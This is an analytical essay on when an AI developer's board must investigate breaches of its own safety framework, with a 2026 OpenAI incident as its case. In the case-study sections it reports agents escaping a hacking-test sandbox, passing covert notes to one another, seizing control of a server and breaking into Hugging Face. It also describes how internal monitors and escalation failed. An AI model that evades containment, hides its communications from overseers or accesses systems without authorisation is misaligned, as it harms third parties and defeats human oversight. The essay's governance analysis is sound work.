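# When an AI Developer's Board Must Investigate Possible Breaches of Its Own Safety Policy

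## What boards oversee and what it means to know of a breach

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, which is a written policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks, what safeguards it requires and who decides. Managers carry out the framework and run the business day to day, while the board of directors chooses the chief executive and oversees the company's conduct. Sooner or later a developer will fail to follow its framework, or somebody will suspect that it has, and the board may then have to investigate. People disagree about when it must do so, partly because they mean different things by a breach and by knowing of one.

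Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The names vary (OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy), but the documents cover much the same topics: how the company looks for risks, how it measures them and how much it will accept, what it does to reduce them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Against 65 criteria, which the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. These scores rate the written frameworks, and the companies' practice may be better or worse. The researchers also found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps such as pausing development.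 A company that has promised only to consider a pause can consider one, decide against it, and still comply with its framework. Because a loose framework leaves less to breach, a clean record under one should not reassure a board much.

Some safety commitments are specific enough for a developer to breach. Suppose a developer's framework requires a four-day test of a new model's hacking ability before employees may use the model in their ordinary work. A team leader with a Monday deadline gives two hundred colleagues access on Friday and runs the test the following week. The model behaves well and the test finds nothing alarming. No customer uses the model, nobody outside the company hears what happened, and the only evidence is an access log and the date on the test report. This is still a breach, because the test was meant to help the company choose safeguards before the model had access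 to anyone's files. Until the late test was finished, the company could only guess which safeguards it needed.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work.

### Breaches, incidents and near misses

A breach is a failure to follow the safety framework or a rule made under it, whether or not harm follows. An incident is an event in which the behavior of a model or safeguard caused or could have caused harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not.

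The skipped test is a breach without an incident, since the model did nothing wrong. The case of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, is an incident with no obvious breach. In July 2026, users reported that the model had deleted their files and databases without permission. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI events, classes this as an incident because users suffered direct harm. The deletions do not establish whether OpenAI also broke one of its own rules. Safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a model could pass every test in one and still delete a database.

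A near miss need not involve a breach either. Suppose a model under test finds a hospital's password on the internet and tries it, but the hospital happened to change the password the day before. The sandbox met every requirement in the framework, but the requirements were inadequate. By definition, every near miss is an incident, but one that stops short of its full damage.

The word "breach" causes confusion in practice because computer security specialists use it to mean a break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) uses it in that sense. The article covers the aftermath of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A break-in by a model is an incident, which may or may not involve a breach of the developer's framework.

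"Incident" is just as ambiguous. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026, and that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under the wider definition above, an agent taking over somebody else's website still seems to be an incident. A board that asked only for a list of "security incidents" would therefore not have heard about the wiki.

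### From the engineer to the director

Several layers of people usually stand between the person who first sees something odd and the directors, and each layer decides what to pass up. On-call staff are at the bottom and take turns answering automatic alerts at any hour. A safety team above them tests models and designs safeguards. Outsiders can find it hard to tell even which teams make up this layer. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

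Above the specialists, OpenAI has a management group called the Safety Advisory Group. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its role, though the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The group reviews the test results for each model the framework covers, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and recommends what to do. It also oversees adherence to the framework. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions and can do so without the group. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. So if the possible breach were a decision by the chief executive, the group would have to question the person to whom its members owed their positions.

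OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The committee governs safety and security practices at both organizations. The operating company also has its own board, so "the board" could mean either one. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from the leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework's account of who does what doesn't name any event that requires the committee to use its powers.

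Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) puts one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy and receiving reports that someone has not followed it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, sit above that officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports and prompt notice of any that proves true and involves a material safety risk. The company regularly briefs the Trust on its risk assessments.

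### The ladder of knowledge

Lawyers and regulators use several standards for how much a person must know before they have a duty to act. These can be ranked from the one that requires the most actual awareness by the director to the one that requires the least.

| Rung | What brings the duty into being |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The director is in fact aware of the breach. |
| Conscious disregard | The director knows of a warning sign, and would fail in the duty by choosing to do nothing about it. |
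| Reasonable suspicion | There are grounds that would lead a careful person to think a breach may have occurred, short of proof. |
| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable person in the director's position would have known, so the law treats the director as knowing. |
| Event trigger | An event on a list has happened, whatever anyone believes about its cause. |

The order is rough. Conscious disregard is a fault rather than a level of knowledge, but it belongs in the order because it presupposes a duty that begins with a warning sign (lawyers call it a "red flag"), meaning information suggesting that a breach may have happened or may be about to happen. Reasonable suspicion and constructive knowledge are easy to confuse because both are judged by the standard of a hypothetical reasonable person. Reasonable suspicion depends on how that person would interpret the facts the director has. Constructive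 knowledge also covers facts the director should have had but didn't.

A single small event separates the rungs. At two in the morning a monitoring tool raises an alert: an agent in a test has been probing machines outside its sandbox. Under the company's rules, whoever sees such an alert must pause the test and tell the safety team. The engineer on duty takes the probing for a harmless side effect, closes the alert with a one-line note and lets the test run on. That is a breach. No director hears about it. (Something not very different happened at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when on-call staff looked into an alert and advised that the test run need not stop.)

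If the duty requires actual knowledge, the directors have none. The engineer knows about the alert, and the law sometimes attributes an employee's knowledge to the company, but that does not make any director aware of it. Nor has any director consciously disregarded a warning sign, because nobody showed them one. There would be at least a case to answer if the closed alert had appeared in a monthly summary and the chair of the safety committee had read that line and done nothing.

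The result is less clear under a standard of reasonable suspicion. The log and the note together would probably make a careful reader think that someone had broken the pause rule, so grounds for suspicion exist, but two or three layers below the board. If it is enough for someone in the company to have those grounds, the duty to investigate has already begun. If the directors themselves must have them, the duty begins only when someone escalates the matter to them.

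Constructive knowledge depends on what directors should have learned through the reporting system. Monitoring tools at a large developer may raise thousands of alerts, and no reasonable director reads them all. But a reasonable safety committee might well have required a report on every case in which an agent reached outside its sandbox. If so, the law could treat the directors as knowing what such a report would have contained, and their ignorance would be no defence.

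An event trigger avoids these questions about people's states of mind. If the list of triggers includes "any alert of activity outside a sandbox", an inquiry starts when the alert sounds, whatever the engineer thinks. The same alert would not start an inquiry if the list covered only confirmed intrusions into another company's systems, so the result depends on how well the list's drafters foresaw the danger. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its staff. When one of its monitors pages the safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule covers stopping a run rather than informing directors, but it has the same structure in that it puts the burden on whoever wants to carry on.

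### Inquiry, investigation and decision

The duty might be to do any of three things, and arguments about it often go wrong because each side has a different one in mind. The first is a preliminary inquiry, a short look to decide whether a full investigation is needed. In the case of the night alert, someone would read the log, talk to the engineer and check the pause rule, which might take a day or two. The second is an investigation, a full effort to establish what happened, whether anyone broke a rule, who knew and what must change. It can take months and involve outside lawyers. The third is a decision on what to do about the findings, which could be to stop using the model, discipline someone, rewrite the rule, tell a regulator or do nothing. The engineer who closed the alert did all three alone in about a minute. A board can be obliged to find out what happened without being obliged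 to punish anyone, and a low threshold is far easier to defend for a two-day inquiry than for a six-month investigation.

Developers' own procedures partly separate the stages. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), staff first assess whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then investigate its root cause, scope and impact, and the company determines whether it must report the incident to the authorities. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a newer scheme, from September 2026, that lets any employee flag a case in which a model departs from its goals, instructions or safety constraints. After a first assessment, the case goes onto one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It has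 set no timetable for complex cases.

Both procedures start from a model's behaviour. Investigating root cause, scope and impact does not include asking whether somebody broke the framework, though an investigator might discover that along the way. OpenAI addresses that question in the *Preparedness Framework*, where it commits to track and "appropriately investigate" possible noncompliance that someone reports or that otherwise comes to light. So investigators could examine the technical side of an incident thoroughly without asking about a breach. The skipped test would not trigger the incident procedures at all, because the model did nothing unusual, so somebody would have to notice the dates.

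There are four views on when a board's duty to find out about a breach begins. They draw on company law, finance, product safety, nuclear regulation and the new law on AI. The first is that the duty begins when directors learn of a breach or a warning sign. The second is that reasonable suspicion is enough, and directors may not wait for proof. The third is that certain events should be listed in advance, and an inquiry should start automatically whenever one occurs. The fourth is that a board should regularly check whether the company follows its framework, without waiting for a warning.

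## The warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's staff saw at least three warning signs in the seven weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Two employees had also reportedly complained to executives about how the company monitored its tests. Nothing public shows that any of this reached a director before the intrusion. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a blog post on 26 August 2026. The technical report gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute, but it is much vaguer about the company's own people, who appear under general labels such as "responders", "leaders" and "an internal team".

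The intrusion began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, without the safeguards it puts on its commercial models, to find out the most that the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the models cheated because they came to regard some tasks as impossible.

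### Three signs in seven weeks

The problems began in training, before the July tests. On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note for other agents on a shared server in OpenAI's research environment. Others found the note and left their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet from environments where OpenAI did not allow it. OpenAI says that around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of disallowed internet access.

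OpenAI has not said which team this was, what it decided or whom it told. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew of the internet access in late May, which is fair if one team's knowledge counts as the company's. Agents kept using the message board until July, and the research model behind the intrusion did some of its training in those weeks. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorized messaging between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A response in May might therefore have produced a model less inclined to behave this way, as well as putting the company on its guard.

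OpenAI's staff seem to have missed an even earlier sign. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence told Reuters that it looked like an attempt to map or test part of Hugging Face's network, though they found no sign that the attempt had succeeded (*OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times). OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May. It had described an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day, but the researchers thought the probing went further. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching it could have prevented the July intrusion. He may be right, but a rule about passing warnings upward would not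 have helped, because nobody inside the company appears to have known about this one.

Staff did investigate the alert of 27 June. A security tool had detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They worked out that agents were using the shared server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then decided that the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

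The on-call staff may understandably have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack and OpenAI had removed safeguards so that they would do it as well as they could. But OpenAI had not meant agents in separate runs to write to one another, and the responders had found that they were doing so. The inquiry also seems to have missed the most serious fact, which is that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server the day before. OpenAI says it discovered this on 5 July. In effect, the staff held a preliminary inquiry, correctly identified the message board, and closed the matter too early to learn about the takeover. OpenAI does not say whether they told anyone above them.

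Late on 4 July the server failed under the agents' heavy use. After an alert on 5 July, staff opened a security incident. This time the responders found that agents had created an account and installed software without permission, and recognized that the agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and put a rebuilt server into service. On 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes the server's software. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

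This sign reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, which is higher than any of the others is known to have gone. They treated it as damage to repair. According to OpenAI, they were not aware at the time of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and a team had seen an agent using it in May, but that information had not reached these leaders. Had they known, they might have asked why agents in separate tests were cooperating, which rebuilding a server could not explain.

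An earlier account seems to conflict with this one. In early August, OpenAI executives described the events at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which draws on that talk, reports that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages in early July and then took away their ability to post. In the blog post three weeks later, OpenAI called the clearing of the message board a side effect of rebuilding the server. Both accounts could be true, since engineers may have known about messages that their leaders had not heard of. But the public has only OpenAI's account of what those leaders knew, which matters a great deal. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that also published findings in August, examined the models' behavior.

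OpenAI has partly conceded this. In its technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should". The blog post's wording is the stronger admission, because it means that somebody ought to have responded earlier, not only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI is also more open about causes in the blog post, where it lists weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings among the contributing factors.

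Even "should" is not an admission that anyone broke a rule. Letting the run continue on 27 June was a bad decision in hindsight, but whether it was also a breach depends on what OpenAI's internal rules required of on-call staff that day. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules left a good deal to judgment. By August, it had reconstructed its agents' actions in great detail but was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its own response.

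### The intrusion and its discovery

The main events after the restart, by OpenAI's dates, were these:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and copy some private data. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
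| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement to the public. |
| 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the research models it has identified, then stops all training of the main one and its derivatives. |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the intrusion had ended. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company had not noticed what its agent was doing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a possible victim itself. The alert of 19 July was about agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff found the link to Hugging Face only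 as they followed up on it.

Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations, where they might have caught the problem sooner. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A director who asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning could have received a truthful yes without learning that the monitors did not cover these evaluations.

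### Warnings sent to executives

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the intrusion. In emails the reporters saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols in response. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) credits the story to Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, and DT Next reprints it as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

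Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, and had asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly each time. In July an outside security firm, Hacktron, told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

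Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took any security report or concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. Pusateri added that OpenAI was still developing its security practices and recognized that it needed to move faster. In the reply as DT Next prints it, Pusateri does not dispute that the employees sent the emails or that executives answered as described.

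The evidence for the warnings is fairly strong, since reporters saw the emails. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is weaker, because it comes from workers the newspaper did not name. As reported, the emails were about monitoring in general and did not accuse anyone of breaking a particular rule, so an executive could have read them as an argument about resources. But monitoring was the right concern to raise, because the reasoning monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong in July.

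As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, these emailed warnings got as far as top executives, while the June alert got only as far as the on-call staff. The reprinted article does not name the executives who received the emails. Employees told the newspaper that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Executives who have considered and rejected a warning have little reason to send it to the board, so an employee who still wants the directors to know must go around the executives.

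Employees who go around executives take risks. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of everyone who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The subpoena grew out of a letter in which 15 attorneys general asked the company not to punish whistleblowers.

### What the directors are known to have heard

The public record of the directors' involvement begins after the intrusion. On 24 July, OpenAI said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The committee must therefore have known of the incident within three days of the public disclosure. The public record does not show when it first heard, or whether anyone had told it about the July outage, the June alert or what the internal team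 saw in May.

OpenAI says in the technical report that the teams responding to the incident reported regularly to executive leadership. It also says that the investigation and repairs went through its established safety governance processes, which it says include the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. It gives no dates for either body's review. The passage covers work done after the discovery, so it does not show what directors knew in June.

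The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, might also have heard about problems through the operating company's board. Kolter is not a member, but under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general has the right to attend all the board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions (Fortune, 2025). But if the June alert stayed with the on-call staff and never reached that board, Kolter could have attended every meeting without hearing of it.

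This does not prove that the directors knew nothing, since a technical report could easily leave out a phone call to a committee chair. But if the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, the directors could not have learned of it from them. Someone lower down would have had to tell the directors directly, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

### California's complaint and Delaware's subpoena

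On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies, continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

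"Ignored or missed" covers both disregarding a known warning sign and failing to notice one, for example because of poor monitoring. OpenAI's account offers some support for each, since staff examined the June alert and let the run continue, while nobody seems to have noticed the probing on 13 May. The allegation about internal policies matters most to the question of a breach. If California proves it, the intrusion involved broken rules as well as misbehaving models. The paragraph that makes the allegation does not identify the policies, so outsiders cannot yet compare them with what staff did in June and July.

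OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News, puts the number OpenAI has made public at 27. The total does not distinguish cases OpenAI knew about when they happened from those it found afterwards in old logs. That difference is crucial to a board's duty, because 80 cases known at the time would have been a pattern that somebody should have shown the directors.

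Pusateri answered that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes a longer version of the reply, in which Pusateri pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems, so the point about other labs is fair, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI had signs of its own and failed to act on them.

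The two sides also disagree about how open the company has been. When Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, the company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In the complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and says it has received little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

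California and OpenAI also differ on how the company learned of the intrusion. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. In the technical report, the discovery starts with OpenAI's own alert on 19 July. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's public comments fit the report's sequence. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the company said that it had detected an intrusion the week before but had only just learned that OpenAI was responsible.

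The two versions differ less than they seem to. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July. It began to suspect its own agents after an internal alert, and Hugging Face's evidence then strengthened the link. The disagreement affects how harshly to judge OpenAI's monitoring, which worked late in the company's version and hardly worked at all in the state's. In both versions, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion while it was happening.

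California has sued the two organizations for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders, civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. The complaint names no director, although it leaves room for up to 100 more defendants the state has yet to identify. A court could decide the whole case without considering when the board should have investigated.

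That question is more likely to come up in Delaware. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs what its directors owe it. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the company's restructuring for more than a year before declining to object to it (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* reported in November 2026 that the department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which is a demand for information rather than an accusation. If Delaware obtains the committee's minutes and the messages sent to its members, it could establish when the directors first heard that something was wrong.

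## What AI law and developers' own rules already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers, but none appears to require a board of directors to investigate a possible breach. The laws require companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents to the state. In California and Illinois, companies must also tell their directors what employees have reported internally. A legal duty to investigate arises only indirectly, when a company promises in its framework to investigate possible breaches, as OpenAI has, and must then keep that promise.

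### How a framework becomes binding

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), most of which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including responding to serious incidents, managing the risk from models it uses internally, and using governance practices to ensure that its staff carry out the framework.

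Each company decides the substance of these disclosures. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting public bodies verify their claims about it. A company must describe its internal governance, but it could comply by describing a system in which the board plays almost no part.

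A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the penalty for failing to do so is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If the published framework required the four-day test, skipping it would break the law, even though the model behaved well. The act does not specify how to count violations, so giving two hundred colleagues early access to the untested model might be one violation or two hundred. The maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it, so the fine alone is unlikely to worry many boards.

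Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. The office will need them because a breach like the skipped test leaves no evidence outside the company.

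A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose the team leader's superiors had dropped the four-day test on Thursday, a day before the colleagues got access, and published the change three weeks later. The company could argue that it had complied with the framework in force on Friday. The attorney general could reply that the company must comply with its published framework, which still required the test on Friday. It is unclear from the act who would be right, so a director has reason to check when the framework was amended as carefully as when a test was run.

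A separate rule gives boards a better reason to look for breaches. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A company therefore needs some basis for saying it has complied. If nobody has read an access log that contains evidence of a breach, the company may be acting in good faith, but it would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

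A large developer can't always stay silent, because whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. But this duty applies when a company makes a model available to third parties. The research model that accounted for most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release, so OpenAI might never have had to publish one about it.

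SB 53 could also affect directors' duties under company law. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that, for companies covered by SB 53, the board's duty of oversight under Delaware law now rests partly on compliance with a statute, rather than only on how important the risk is to the business.

### Which incidents the state must hear about

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

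- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

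A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Most of these conditions are very hard to meet. The public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion describe stolen data and credentials but no deaths or injuries. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but probably not in the sense that requires a report.

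The clause on deception comes closest to applying. It requires no injury, and agents had secretly taken administrator-level control of a server inside OpenAI. But the clause excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could say that it set up ExploitGym to make agents hack. California could answer that OpenAI wanted the agents to hack the test's targets, not its own servers. They could also dispute whether taking over a server is deception and whether it increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company's lawyers could conclude in good faith that neither the June alert nor the July intrusion was reportable.

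Some legislators want a wider definition. The 22 July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would also drop the injury requirement for unauthorized access to weights. The July intrusion would be much easier to classify under this definition.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and notifies the office in writing. This requirement covers more of what happens before a release than any other part of the act. But it applies to the developer's risk assessments, not its compliance with its own rules, so a summary could be accurate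 and complete without mentioning that staff had skipped a test.

The public will see little of this, because the incident reports, the summaries and employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Outsiders will not be able to use either publication to match an incident to a particular board.

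### What employees report and directors receive

The act directly involves directors only through an internal reporting channel for employees. Every large developer must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Ignoring the framework violates the act, so these employees can report that someone has skipped a required test. The company must send the employee a monthly update on "the status of the large frontier developer's investigation" and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person.

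The monthly update required by SB 53 presupposes an investigation, but the act does not expressly require one or specify who should conduct it. An update reading "we looked at this and decided to take no action" might satisfy the act. The company's duty to its directors is to inform them. Once they have read a report describing a possible breach, they can no longer say that nobody told them, but SB 53 does not specify what they must do next.

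Serious harm can occur within the three months a developer has to tell its directors about a report. Less than seven weeks passed between an OpenAI team's discovery of the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face. If a team member had used the channel on the day of the discovery, OpenAI could have waited until August, after the break-in, to tell its directors and still met the deadline.

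The channel might have helped more with the two employees who reportedly emailed executives about poor monitoring. If they had sent the same warnings through the channel, and the warnings had qualified, the company would have had to show the directors both the warnings and the executives' answer, perhaps well before July. But the warnings might not have qualified, since a general worry about monitoring isn't obviously a report of a violation or of a specific danger.

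The channel is also limited to "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the training servers and comes across a message board might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but the company doesn't have to give them access to this channel, and it is required to pass reports to directors only if they come through it.

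SB 53 also may not protect a covered employee who writes directly to a director who doesn't work at the company. It protects covered employees who disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, and an outside director isn't clearly any of these. The general whistleblower law may fill the gap, but an employee deciding whether to email the chair of a safety committee would probably want a clearer answer.

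SB 53's main terms still stood in November 2026. That month, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds a recommendation that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Breaches would then be easier to identify because every developer would have to meet the same minimum. None of the recommendations in either account would give directors a new duty.

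California passed two related laws in September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The legislature had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. The governor's panel wants to make outside oversight mandatory, which suggests the new laws do not already require it.

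### New York and Illinois

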